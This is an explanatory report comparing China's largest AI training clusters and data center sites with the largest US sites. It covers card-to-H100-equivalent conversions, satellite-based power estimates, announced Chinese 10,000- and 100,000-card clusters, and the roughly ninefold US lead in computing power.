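# The Largest AI Training Clusters in China Compared with Those in the United States

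## What counts as a training cluster, and how can clusters of different chips be compared?

An AI training cluster is a large group of specialized chips, networked closely enough to train one AI model together. Training, the stage at which a model learns from data, takes so much calculation that cluster size limits what a developer can build. The United States has restricted sales of the strongest chips to China since October 2022, so the size of Chinese clusters is one of the few visible signs of how well that policy works. Epoch AI, a research organization, tracks large AI data centers through satellite images and public records. It estimates that the largest site in China has about a tenth of the computing power of the largest in the United States, or somewhat less.

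Calculating that fraction takes several conversions. Chinese companies and state operators usually announce a cluster's size as a number of cards, but one card can have many times the computing power of another. Outside analysts rarely know which cards a cluster contains, so they have to infer this from the buildings and cooling equipment they can see.

### Cards, clusters and sites

A card is one AI accelerator, a processor that performs many multiplications at once. People in China usually measure a cluster by its number of cards. A wanka (万卡) cluster has 10,000 cards, and the next step up is the 100,000-card cluster (十万卡). Nvidia, the American market leader, calls its cards GPUs. Huawei sells its cards under the name Ascend. Alibaba designs its cards through its chip unit T-Head, and Baidu through Kunlunxin.

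A single card would take far too long to train a leading model. According to figures in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took around 500 trillion trillion operations. One Nvidia H100, a card that first shipped in 2022, would need about 8,000 years to do that at its peak speed. The run used the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, which would finish in a month at peak speed but take longer in practice.

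The cards in such a run work in steps. In each step they process different batches of data, or hold different parts of the model, and must exchange their results before the next step can begin. A card does no useful work while it waits for data. Leading models now need tens of thousands of cards, according to an Epoch AI report on Huawei's chip plans, and the time lost to communication grows at that scale. Fast links between cards help keep utilization high, meaning the share of the cards' peak computing power that goes into useful model calculations. For the same reason, operators pack dozens of cards into a single rack. Nvidia's NVL72 rack links 72 cards, and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 "supernode" goes further by linking 384 cards in 16 racks so that they work as one machine.

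Serving users (inference) is easier than training to spread over machines with no fast link between them, because each request needs only a small group of cards.

A site, by contrast, is one data center or a campus of nearby buildings. Most outside estimates are for sites. Epoch AI counts buildings as one site if they share an owner or operator and are close together, as a rule of thumb less than 10 kilometers apart, and it warns that they "may or may not be networked together." Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) also points out that one training run does not necessarily occupy a whole site, since an operator can run many jobs in parallel or divide the machines among customers. A site's total is therefore an upper limit on what one run there could use. A developer could in principle link several sites for a single run, but that adds points of failure,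 and Epoch AI's best guess is that training in one place will remain the norm for the next couple of years.

The true figure can be far below the limit. DeepSeek, the Chinese model developer, plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei cards at a data center in Inner Mongolia, TechNode (2026) reported in September, citing a Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources. The company intends to use the cards to serve users and has no current plans to train on them, so the project would rank high in a list of sites but would not count as a training cluster.

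### H100-equivalents

To put unlike cards on one scale, analysts express each as a fraction of an H100. The unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, and the calculation in Epoch AI's *Methodology* amounts to this:

H100e = (number of cards × peak 8-bit operations per second of one card) ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The divisor is the peak 8-bit speed of one H100. Epoch AI uses 8-bit speed because most leading training runs use 8-bit numbers, a coarse and fast format. Nvidia's data sheet lists double the speed used here, but the chip can reach that only by skipping part of the work when many of the values are zero. Epoch AI halves Nvidia's figure because, to its knowledge, most leading training runs do not use this shortcut.

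*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, attempts to count every AI chip China can access. For each type of chip, it gives the number of units and their total in H100e. Dividing the total by the number of units gives conversion factors for the chips common in China. For example, its 650,000 Ascend 910Cs total 498,971 H100e, or 0.77 each.

| Card | Designer | H100e per card | 100,000 cards in H100e |
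|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | Nvidia | 1.0 | 100,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 0.77 | 77,000 |
| Ascend 910B | Huawei | 0.34 | 34,000 |
| Hygon cards (average) | Hygon | 0.17 | 17,000 |
| H20 | Nvidia | 0.15 | 15,000 |
| T-Head cards (average) | Alibaba | 0.15 | 15,000 |
| Kunlun cards (average) | Baidu | 0.13 | 13,000 |

An announced cluster of 100,000 cards can thus be equivalent to 100,000 H100e, or to 15,000 or slightly less. In the United States the figure can be far higher, because each Nvidia B200 or B300 equals about 2.5 H100e. The factors for Hygon, Alibaba and Baidu are averages over all the chips each company has sold, so a new model may perform much better. The Huawei factors are uncertain because they depend on the company's own specifications, and ChinaTalk considers it an open question how well the chips meet them.

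### What the unit leaves out

H100e compares peak arithmetic speeds and nothing else. Memory, networking, software and utilization do not enter into it.

A chip's ranking depends on the task, as the H20 shows. Nvidia designed it for China to fit under American limits on arithmetic speed, and gave it unusually high memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory. Bandwidth tends to limit how fast a model can write an answer, because the model must read its stored parameters repeatedly and does little arithmetic each time. ChinaTalk therefore calls the H20 arguably more powerful than the H100 for serving users. Training requires far more arithmetic, so counting an H20 as 0.15 of an H100 is fairer for that purpose.

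The conversion factor for the H800, by contrast, overstates the chip's performance. Nvidia slowed the H800's links to other cards to comply with the 2022 export rules, but left its arithmetic speed roughly equal to the H100's. Its factor is still 1.0, even though slow links do the most harm in large clusters like those compared here.

For Chinese chips, the most important factor that H100e omits is probably software. Epoch AI judges Huawei's programming tools, called CANN, to be far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, and expects Ascend cards to perform below their H100e value in practice. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips in general as buggy, unstable and badly documented, and predicts that developers in China will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. H100e also omits the advantage Huawei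 gets from its large supernodes. There is no agreed way to adjust H100e for these factors. A cluster of 100,000 Ascend 910Cs has 77,000 H100e on paper, but its performance in a training run depends on the utilization its engineers can reach.

### From a satellite image to an estimate

Cards give off a lot of heat, and the equipment that removes it has to stand outdoors, on the roof or beside the building, so Epoch AI can identify it in images. Epoch AI finds a site through news reports, company statements or older databases, obtains high-resolution images of it, and looks for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. It then counts the cooling units and, where the image is sharp enough, the fans on each one. From the type and size of a unit, it estimates how much heat the unit can remove, using a statistical model it fitted to the specifications of hundreds of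 cooling products.

Epoch AI multiplies the cooling capacity of each unit by the number of units, then divides by an allowance for heat from other sources. The result is the IT power, the electrical power in megawatts available to the computing hardware, excluding power used for cooling. The hardware may draw less than this. Epoch AI could check the cooling model against a permit in one case, a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers of two fans each. The model gave 210.5 MW of cooling capacity, almost exactly the figure in the permit.

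The step from megawatts to chips is less reliable. Epoch AI usually does not know which cards a building holds, so it infers them from estimates of who owned which chips at the time, assuming that cards go into service about three months after their sale. It then divides IT power by the power per card, with an allowance for the rest of the server and the network, to get the number of cards, and uses the H100e formula to convert that number to H100 equivalents.

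Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows how such an estimate is made. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) excludes the northern zone because its buildings have too few cooling towers for modern AI servers. That leaves four buildings with dense cooling and 286 MW of IT power capacity. Three of them appeared to be running. Colored smears over the fans in some images showed that the blades were turning, and there seemed to be water vapor over one building. *Huawei Horinger*, the campus's entry in Epoch AI's dataset, also multiplies the capacity by the reported share of racks in use across the district, about 76%, and reaches 170 MW for the three working buildings. Huawei's sales record, with a four-month lag, suggested that they held about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. Together these chips amount to an estimated 81,000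 H100e, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

Power accounts for only part of that spread. Epoch AI says estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, which for 170 MW means between about 120 and 240 MW. Misreading equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for one building. Additional documents improve the estimates. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources put the total power of each building, including cooling, between 139 and 190 MW. Epoch AI's entries for the Chinese sites are based mainly on images, chip supply and some company disclosures. Epoch AI's dataset also omits sites that nobody has found. It estimates that the dataset covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in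 early December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

### How much the assumed chip matters

At the start of November 2026, Epoch AI estimated the computing power of Huawei's site at Wuhu, in eastern China, at 97,000 H100e. On November 6, in *AI data centers updates*, it cut the figure to 53,000. The power estimate barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW, but the list of chips did. Epoch AI had previously listed 100,700 Ascend 910Cs. It now listed 22,800 of them, together with 33,300 of the older 910B, 33,100 of the newer Ascend 950PR and 83,600 H20s. The number of chips therefore rose to about 173,000, while the estimated computing power fell by 45%. The chip counts do not quite match Epoch AI's totals. By the factors above, the old list comes to about 77,000 H100e and the new one to about 58,000. Epoch AI gave no reason for the new mix.

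Epoch AI made a larger cut to its estimate for Alibaba's site in Zhangbei, northwest of Beijing. Its June 2026 data gave the site 66,000 H100e from September 2025 and about 130,000 from January 2026. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei*, last updated on July 14, lists 16,000 and 32,000 for the same dates, with the H20 as the assumed chip. Epoch AI again doesn't explain the cut, but it probably changed its chip assumption, because both figures fell to about a quarter while the timetable of the buildings stayed the same. A new reading of the images would more likely have moved the dates, or changed the figure for one group of buildings more than the other.

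Either revision is larger than the usual error in the power estimate. The same doubt applies to the site at the top of the Chinese list, a campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, that belongs to the data center operator VNET. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* gives it 221 MW and 123,000 H100e, or about 560 H100e per megawatt, on the assumption that it holds Ascend 910Cs. Zhangbei, with its H20s, gets about 190 per megawatt. If Ulanqab also held H20s, the same 221 MW would amount to about 42,000 H100e. Epoch AI names ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok, as the chips' owner and user, but marks both as speculative.

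## What 10,000-card and 100,000-card clusters have Chinese companies and state operators announced?

Some of the clusters that Chinese companies have announced are running, others are planned, and a few are only the largest size a product could reach in theory. News reports don't always distinguish between these. The table sorts the main announcements since mid-2025. Most card counts come from the companies, but those for DeepSeek and Z.ai come from unnamed sources. The H100e column uses the conversion factors given earlier and is no more reliable than they are.

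| Status | Cluster | Cards | Chip | Announced or reported | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | Sugon 8000 | 100,000 | Hygon and others | July 2026 | 17,000 |
| Running | Meituan's cluster for LongCat-2.0 | over 50,000 | undisclosed, probably Ascend 910B | June 2026 | 17,000 |
| Running | Shenzhen | about 14,000 | Ascend 910C | March 2026 | 11,000–14,000 |
| Running | Alibaba and China Telecom, Shaoguan | 10,000 | Zhenwu | April 2026 | 1,500 |
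| Running | Z.ai, several clusters | over 10,000 each | undisclosed, probably Ascend | July 2026 | unknown |
| Partly running | Z.ai, 1-gigawatt site | unknown | undisclosed, probably Ascend | July 2026 | unknown |
| Planned | DeepSeek, Inner Mongolia | at least 160,000 | Ascend 950DT | September 2026 | 65,000–84,000 |
| Planned | Shaoguan after expansion | 100,000 | Zhenwu | April 2026 | 15,000 |
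| Planned | JD Cloud | 100,000 | Moore Threads | September 2026 | unknown |
| Planned | Second Sugon system | 100,000 | undisclosed | July 2026 | unknown |
| Design limit | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 cluster | 160,000 | Ascend 910C | June 2025 | 123,000 |
| Design limit | Huawei Atlas 950 SuperCluster | 524,288 | Ascend 950DT | September 2025 | 265,000 |

The list omits Baidu, China Mobile and China Unicom. Sugon's cluster has about twice as many cards as Meituan's but roughly the same computing power. No running cluster on the list with a known card count comes near the 123,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates for the VNET campus in Ulanqab.

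The Ascend 950DT, Huawei's new training chip, needs its own conversion factor. Lockwood's online compilation of Huawei's specifications lists 1,034 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the fastest version, or 0.52 of an H100. Huawei also makes versions with fewer working cores. The slowest should reach about 0.41 of an H100, if speed is proportional to the number of cores.

### Clusters in operation

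Sugon, a supercomputer maker also known as Dawning, declared its Sugon 8000 complete on July 10, 2026, and called it the first 100,000-card AI cluster built entirely from Chinese technology. The press text *曙光8000正式落成，国产AI基础设施正式迈入十万卡时代* (2026) names Hygon among the chip suppliers but gives neither the card model nor the total speed, so the estimate of 17,000 H100e assumes average Hygon cards. Sugon built the machine for scientific simulation as well as AI, and it supports both 64-bit and 8-bit calculations. The 64-bit circuits take up space on a chip without adding to its H100e.

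It is unclear whether any single job has used all 100,000 cards. In July Sugon reported that it had optimized more than 300 applications for the machine and that more than 70 of them had scaled to 10,000 cards. In October Wang and Ma (2026), in *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications*, reported in the state newspaper Global Times that over 20 applications were "running on the full system." That could mean that each application used every card at once, or only that they ran on the finished machine. The results Sugon presented in October were scientific, ranging from the properties of materials to simulations of celestial bodies. Sugon lists large AI models among the machine's uses, but it did not name one trained there in either July or October. It also sells access to universities, companies and individuals through a national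 computing network, so many small jobs probably share the machine most of the time.

The Shenzhen cluster, which went into service on March 26, 2026, has far fewer cards but is more clearly an AI training cluster. DIGITIMES Asia's *Shenzhen launches China's first full-stack domestic 14,000P AI cluster* puts it at roughly 14,000 Ascend 910Cs and 14,000 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second). These figures are inconsistent. A supernode of 384 such cards delivers up to 300 petaflops, according to a keynote by Huawei's Eric Xu (2025), *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, so 14,000 cards would deliver about 10,900, almost exactly the 11,000 petaflops of the cluster's second phase. The card count may therefore leave out the first phase, of 3,000 petaflops, in which case the whole cluster has about 18,000 cards, or 14,000 H100e.

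DIGITIMES Asia also reports an overall utilization rate of 92% for Shenzhen. This is probably the share of capacity that customers have booked, because no large training run gets close to 92% of its cards' peak speed. The 93% "linearity" reached in training Huawei's Pangu-718B model on the first phase is more informative. Linearity is the speed-up from adding cards, as a share of the speed-up that perfect scaling would give. A small loss at a few thousand cards can become a large one at 100,000, so the result is weak evidence of how well the bigger clusters scale.

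Failures become more frequent with size too. The operators reported a daily failure rate of 0.3 per thousand for the first phase. If that is the share of cards that fail in a day, a 100,000-card cluster would have about 30 failures daily. The American company Meta had a somewhat higher rate when it trained Llama 3.1 on 16,000 cards. That run stopped 419 times in 54 days, according to 陶 (2026), in *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*. At the same rate, a run on 100,000 cards would stop nearly 50 times a day. After each interruption, engineers or software must isolate the fault and restart the run from its last saved state.

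In April 2026, Alibaba and the state operator China Telecom launched a data center in Shaoguan, Guangdong province, with 10,000 of Alibaba's Zhenwu cards. Quartz reported that they expect to expand it to 100,000. If the cards perform at the average for Alibaba's chips, the first 10,000 have the computing power of 1,500 H100s, and the full 100,000 would have less than Meituan's cluster. Even if the cards were three times faster than average, the current cluster would have less than half the computing power of Shenzhen's.

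Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, may have a much larger facility. TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that by July 2026 the company had finished a data center of about one gigawatt, using only Chinese chips, and had switched on part of it. The company intends to train its models there and also runs several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each. All of this comes from one unnamed person, who gave neither the location nor the chip supplier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*. Huawei is the likely supplier, since Z.ai reportedly trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Huawei's Ascend cards.

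Z.ai could well have the largest training site in China one day, but it is unlikely to have filled this site's gigawatt of power capacity with working chips yet. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026), written for the newsletter Tech Buzz China, estimates that 16,000 Ascend cards in supernodes draw about 23 megawatts. At that rate, a full gigawatt would supply roughly 700,000 cards. Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips to all its customers in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, which doubts that China can produce chips fast enough to fill such buildings.

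### Plans for 100,000 cards or more

JD Cloud, the cloud arm of the online retailer JD.com, plans a cluster of 100,000 GPUs from the Chinese chip designer Moore Threads. The companies want to train JD's JoyAI models on it and rent capacity to other firms. Moore Threads gave no completion date or chip model in its statement of September 9, 2026, as relayed by Global Times' *Chinese firms plan to build 100,000-GPU AI cluster* (2026), so the plan cannot be reliably converted into H100e. The company says its existing clusters range from thousands to tens of thousands of GPUs.

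Two days before that statement, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a plan for the current five-year period that calls for clusters with 10,000, 100,000 or more cards. Because the ministry set the goal in cards, regardless of their speed, companies are probably encouraged to announce round numbers of cards even when each card is slow. Sugon, too, has started on a second 100,000-card system, with the AI for Science Institute in Beijing.

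DeepSeek's plan is the largest by computing power, although the company intends to use the cluster for serving users, not for training. Its 160,000 or more Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia would have the computing power of 65,000 to 84,000 H100s, depending on the chip version, or about four to five times that of the Sugon 8000. TechNode reports that these cards would fill only part of a site planned for about a gigawatt, and that the schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make.

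### Huawei's largest clusters exist only as designs

Huawei's figure of 160,000 cards has caused confusion. In June 2025, Huawei Cloud head Zhang Ping'an announced that 432 CloudMatrix supernodes could be linked into one cluster of up to 160,000 cards, according to Huanqiu's *华为云基于CloudMatrix384的昇腾AI云服务全面上线* (2025). Two months later, Gizmochina described a 160,000-card cluster that had already run "without major incidents for more than two years."

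That cannot be right, because Huawei only launched this supernode in March 2025. In September 2025 Xu said that more than 300 had been deployed across over 20 customers, so a single cluster of 432 is very unlikely. The 160,000 figure is the maximum number of cards the network can connect. Huawei reported delivering more than 1,000 of these supernodes by September 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). That is at least 384,000 cards if every supernode is full, enough for two clusters of the maximum size. But Huawei has sold them to customers in many industries, so the total doesn't show how large any one cluster is.

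In September 2025, Huawei presented a more ambitious plan, the Atlas 950 SuperCluster, which would join 64 supernodes of 8,192 Ascend 950DT cards each, for a total of 524,288 cards. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* (2025) gives its peak as 524 exaflops in 8-bit arithmetic. Dividing that by the speed of an H100 gives about 265,000 H100e, more than twice the estimate for the largest Chinese site today. The equipment alone would cover about 64,000 square meters.

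Huawei has since shown much smaller supernodes. The Atlas 950 supernode exhibited in Shanghai in July 2026 had 1,024 cards, although 陶 describes it as expandable to 8,192. When Huawei presented its next supernode in September, Xinhua's *中 화웨이, 차세대 AI 컴퓨팅 인프라 '성텅960슈퍼팟' 공개* (2026) reported that the maximum had risen from 1,024 cards to 4,096. A year earlier, Xu had promised 15,488 for that generation. Huawei could still build a big cluster by connecting more of these smaller supernodes, and Lockwood lists a limit of at least 512,000 cards for the new design. However, more of the traffic would then have to cross the slower network between supernodes.

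There is little sign that Huawei has delivered a cluster near the SuperCluster's size. China's first cluster built on the Ascend 950DT began operating only in mid-November 2026, according to a South China Morning Post story relayed by ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). The cluster is meant for foreign customers and cost about 1 billion yuan ($150 million). Lockwood prices the older 384-card supernode at $8.2 million. At that price, $150 million would buy about 7,000 cards if none of it went to the building. The new chips may be priced differently, but the cluster is probably around a hundredth of the SuperCluster's size.

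### What developers have trained on Chinese cards

The largest training run on Chinese cards with public details is probably the one for LongCat-2.0, a model from the food delivery company Meituan. At the end of June 2026, Meituan announced that it had trained the model on more than 50,000 Chinese cards, according to The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia*. Meituan did not name the cards' maker. In April, unnamed sources had told the Chinese outlet Jiemian that the number was 50,000 to 60,000, according to GMT8 Press.

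Meituan's model card, *LongCat-2.0*, gives the figures needed to work out how much computation the training took. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It consists of many specialized parts, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), so about 48 billion parameters are active at a time. Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens.

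Processing one token takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters afterward takes about four more. That gives the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

Cunningham estimated this total from Meituan's figures. It leaves out some of the computation, such as relating tokens to one another, and is about a fiftieth of Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. If all 1.6 trillion parameters had been active for every token, the run would have needed 33 times as much computation.

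The type of card is also an inference. Meituan disclosed that each card had less memory than an Nvidia H800, which has 80 gigabytes. Cunningham concludes that it was probably Huawei's Ascend 910B, which has 64 gigabytes, or a similar card. The Ascend 910C has too much memory, at 128 gigabytes, though some users had guessed it because Meituan's acknowledgments mention Huawei's communication software.

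To convert operations into days, Cunningham assumes that the cards did useful work at 30% of their peak speed, the utilization Huawei reported for its own run on about 6,000 Ascend cards. Allowing also for time lost to failures, restarts and delays, he estimates about 1.7 million card-days, or 33 days on 50,000 cards. A rough check gives the same answer. An Ascend 910B performs about 336 trillion 16-bit operations per second, half its 8-bit speed. At 30% of that, 50,000 cards would need about 23 days without interruptions, or 33 days if the run made progress 70% of the time. Cunningham considers 40% to 75% possible, which would mean 31 to 58 days.

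Meituan reports only "millions of accelerator-days." Taken literally, that means at least two million, which would be 40 days on 50,000 cards running at an average of about 17% of their peak speed. Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of a post by Meituan's engineers, gives the duration as "more than a month," although Tabbit could not recheck the original and Cunningham writes that Meituan disclosed no duration. Either way, a cluster of the stated size could have done this work in the time available.

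The LongCat-2.0 run shows that a Chinese company can train one model on about 50,000 domestic cards. Meituan reports that it never had to return to an earlier version of the model, but it has not published the run's availability, failure rate or utilization, so it is harder to judge how smoothly the run went or how much time was lost. *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) does give availability for a smaller model trained the year before, with the system available 98.48% of the time over 30 days of training.

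DeepSeek, whose models are better known abroad, seems to have had fewer Huawei cards. According to a transcript of a private talk with investors that leaked in July 2026, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said that DeepSeek had been allocated roughly 16,000 Huawei cards, equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series. The comparison is plausible because, by the factors used here, 16,000 Huawei Ascend cards equal between 7,000 and 12,000 H100s, depending on the Ascend model, and 4,000 Nvidia B200s equal about 10,000.

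It's uncertain what DeepSeek did with them. Reuters reported that Ascend chips were used in training its V4 model, but training has several stages. The most expensive is pre-training, when the model learns from trillions of tokens. In later stages, the model mostly writes answers that are then scored, which resembles serving users. Cunningham finds that 16,000 Ascend cards could handle DeepSeek's current traffic and much of this later work, but he sees no proof that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on them. He thinks DeepSeek and its rival Moonshot still seem to keep their Nvidia cards for the most important runs.

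A larger domestic cluster could train a model on the scale of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Cunningham estimates that K3 requires slightly more than twice as much training computation as LongCat-2.0, assuming the same amount of training data. He estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could complete the final run in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146 days depending on utilization and failures. That run may be a fifth or less of all the computing a developer needs, because developers also run experiments before it and train the model further afterward. He therefore thinks a program on this scale would take 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950-class chips for much of a year. DeepSeek's planned site would have more than enough chips, if the company decided to train on it.

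## How far behind the largest US sites are the largest Chinese ones?

By Epoch AI's latest estimates, the largest US site has about nine times the computing power of the largest Chinese one, but only a little over four times its electrical power. The table covers five large Chinese sites and the three US sites that Epoch AI ranked highest by IT power in November 2026.

| Site | Country | IT power (MW) | H100e | H100e per MW | At this level since | Estimate dated |
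|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | China | 221 | 123,000 | 557 | Dec 2025 | Oct 30, 2026 |
| Huawei Horinger | China | 170 | 81,000 | 476 | Aug 2026 | Nov 6, 2026 |
| Huawei Wuhu | China | 197 | 53,000 | 269 | Nov 2026 | Nov 6, 2026 |
| Envision Galaxy Ulanqab | China | 118 | 48,000 | 407 | Nov 2026 | Nov 1, 2026 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | China | 169 | 32,000 | 189 | Jan 2026 | July 14, 2026 |
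| Colossus 2 | US | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,175 | June 2026 | Aug 12, 2026 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | US | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,237 | Nov 2026 | Nov 1, 2026 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | US | 1,037 | 818,000 | 789 | Oct 2026 | Oct 19, 2026 |

Together the five Chinese sites have 875 MW, slightly more than Abilene, but only a third of Abilene's computing power.

The ranking of the Chinese sites is uncertain. In June 2026 Epoch AI still estimated Zhangbei at about 130,000 H100e, which would make it the largest Chinese site today. The US sites could also rank differently by computing power than by electrical power. Epoch AI expected Meta's Prometheus site to reach about a million H100e in October, more than New Carlisle has.

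### The evidence for Colossus 2 and Ulanqab

Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) uses card counts from SpaceX's S-1, the filing a company makes with US regulators before selling shares to the public. SpaceX listed about 110,000 Nvidia GB200s, then 110,000 GB300s, then an expansion of at least 220,000 more GB300s. Each card counts as about 2.5 H100e. To check that the expansion had happened by June, Epoch AI estimated how much computing hardware the visible cooling equipment (about 850 MW) and the gas turbines (about 900 MW) could support. The count for half of the site's cards therefore depends on that check, but the type of card is hardly in doubt.

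Epoch AI has no such card count for Ulanqab. It counts four finished buildings there and estimates that the first opened in July 2025 with 21,000 H100e, and that two more in November and a fourth in December brought the total to 123,000. These dates assume that the operator needs three months to install the machines once a building is structurally complete. Epoch AI mentions no direct sign of running equipment, such as the moving fans it saw at Horinger. Its latest high-resolution image, from May 6, 2026, shows a fifth building with all its cooling units but no finished roof. That building could open by the end of 2026, so the current estimate may soon be too low.

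Judging by Huawei's disclosures, each Ascend 910C provides roughly 0.76 H100e, so Ulanqab would need about 160,000 of them. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 of these cards in total by the end of March 2026. Ulanqab would have taken 18% of that total, and it would have needed the cards several months earlier, when Huawei had sold fewer. ByteDance could plausibly buy that many, but its role at the site is speculative.

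If the Ulanqab estimate is proportionally as uncertain as the one for Horinger, the true figure could be from about 55,000 to 214,000 H100e. Colossus 2 would have between 5 and 20 times as much computing power. Even if Ulanqab held the same Nvidia cards as Colossus 2, the gap would still be about 4 to 1, because Colossus 2 has more electrical power.

### Horinger, building by building

Cottier and Bye find a wider gap, 14 to 1, because they compare Colossus 2 with Huawei's campus at Horinger. Horinger has 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, while Ulanqab has 11%. After a broad search of the major data center hubs, they concluded that Ulanqab and Huawei's campus at Wuhu were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. By Epoch AI's revised estimates, Wuhu matches or exceeds Horinger only in electrical power.

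Horinger serves as a case study of Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer, which owns the cards there. The site also seems better documented than Ulanqab. Epoch AI has seven high-resolution images of it, compared with four of Ulanqab, and Huawei describes the servers in its own documents as designed mainly for training and running large models.

Epoch AI gives running totals for the campus. Subtracting each from the next shows what each building adds:

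| Building | Zone | In operation | IT power added (MW) | H100e added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | West | June 2025 | 42 | 19,000 |
| 4 | South | May 2026 | 45 | 22,000 |
| 5 | South | August 2026 | 83 | 40,000 |
| 2 | West | December 2026 (expected) | 46 | 23,000 |
| 6 | South | February 2028 (expected) | 135 | 37,000 |

Land clearing began in October 2023. Epoch AI dated each building's opening from construction progress and signs of activity. Building 4 had its cooling towers by March 2026, but a crane still stood over it and no vapor was visible, so Epoch AI did not count it as open. By May the fans were turning and cars were parked in front. For Building 2, Epoch AI relied on a local government notice of a completion filing around September 23 and allowed three months to install the servers.

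Building 6 can reportedly hold 100,000 cards and will get chips from Huawei's Ascend 950 series. Epoch AI assumes these will be 950DTs and lowers the count by about 24%, to 76,000, to allow for empty racks, as it did for the working buildings. It based its estimate of the opening date on how long earlier buildings at Horinger took, roughly two years, and how long it expects a similar building at Wuhu to take, 550 days.

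Epoch AI describes no such discount for Ulanqab. The same discount would cut Ulanqab's 123,000 H100e to about 93,000, not far above Horinger. So Ulanqab's lead within China is much less certain than the US lead over both sites.

### Why the gap in computing power is larger than the gap in electricity

Colossus 2 has 4.3 times as much IT power as Ulanqab, and gets 2.1 times as many H100e from each megawatt. Multiplying the two gives the gap in computing power:

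4.3 × 2.1 ≈ 9

The second factor is the cards' efficiency. Colossus 2 has about 440,000 Nvidia cards, so each accounts for about 2.1 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and network. Each Ascend 910C at Ulanqab would account for about 1.4 kilowatts. The Nvidia card uses about 1.6 times as much electricity as the Ascend but performs 3.3 times as many operations.

Epoch AI inferred the number of cards at Ulanqab from the site's electrical power, so this isn't an independent measurement of efficiency there. But the two companies' specifications also suggest that Huawei's equipment is less efficient than Nvidia's. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, Huawei's 384-card supernode draws about 559 kilowatts and Nvidia's 72-card rack draws 145, and Nvidia's gets 2.3 times as much computing power from each watt. SemiAnalysis,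 a research firm that covers chips and data centers, judged in April 2025 that Huawei was a generation behind in chips but arguably a generation ahead in linking them. Those links help Huawei make up for slower cards by using more of them, which takes more electricity.

The size of the sites therefore matters more than the efficiency of the chips. If Huawei's cards were as efficient as Nvidia's, the gap would shrink from 9:1 to about 4:1. If Ulanqab instead grew to the size of Colossus 2 using the same type of card it has now, it would shrink to about 2:1. In practice the two factors are hard to separate, since a shortage of cards also limits how large a site is worth building.

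### The gap in time

The record for the largest US site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have each held it. xAI's first Colossus reached 100,000 H100e on September 2, 2024. Ulanqab passed that level about 15 months later, around December 1, 2025.

| Date | US record (H100e) | Ulanqab (H100e) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
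| July 1, 2025 | 300,000 | 21,000 | 14 |
| November 1, 2025 | 370,000 | 94,000 | 3.9 |
| December 1, 2025 | 370,000 | 123,000 | 3.0 |
| December 23, 2025 | 470,000 | 123,000 | 3.8 |
| March 23, 2026 | 690,000 | 123,000 | 5.6 |
| June 15, 2026 | 1,112,000 | 123,000 | 9.0 |

The ratio changes a lot because sites grow one building at a time. At the start of December 2025 it was only 3 to 1. Six months later it had tripled, even though nothing had closed in China.

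The lag in time has also grown. The US record had already passed Ulanqab's present 123,000 H100e by February 2025, when Colossus 1 reached 200,000. That was 21 months before November 2026. The general trend gives a similar lag of 22 months, because a ninefold lead is about 3.2 doublings at seven months each.

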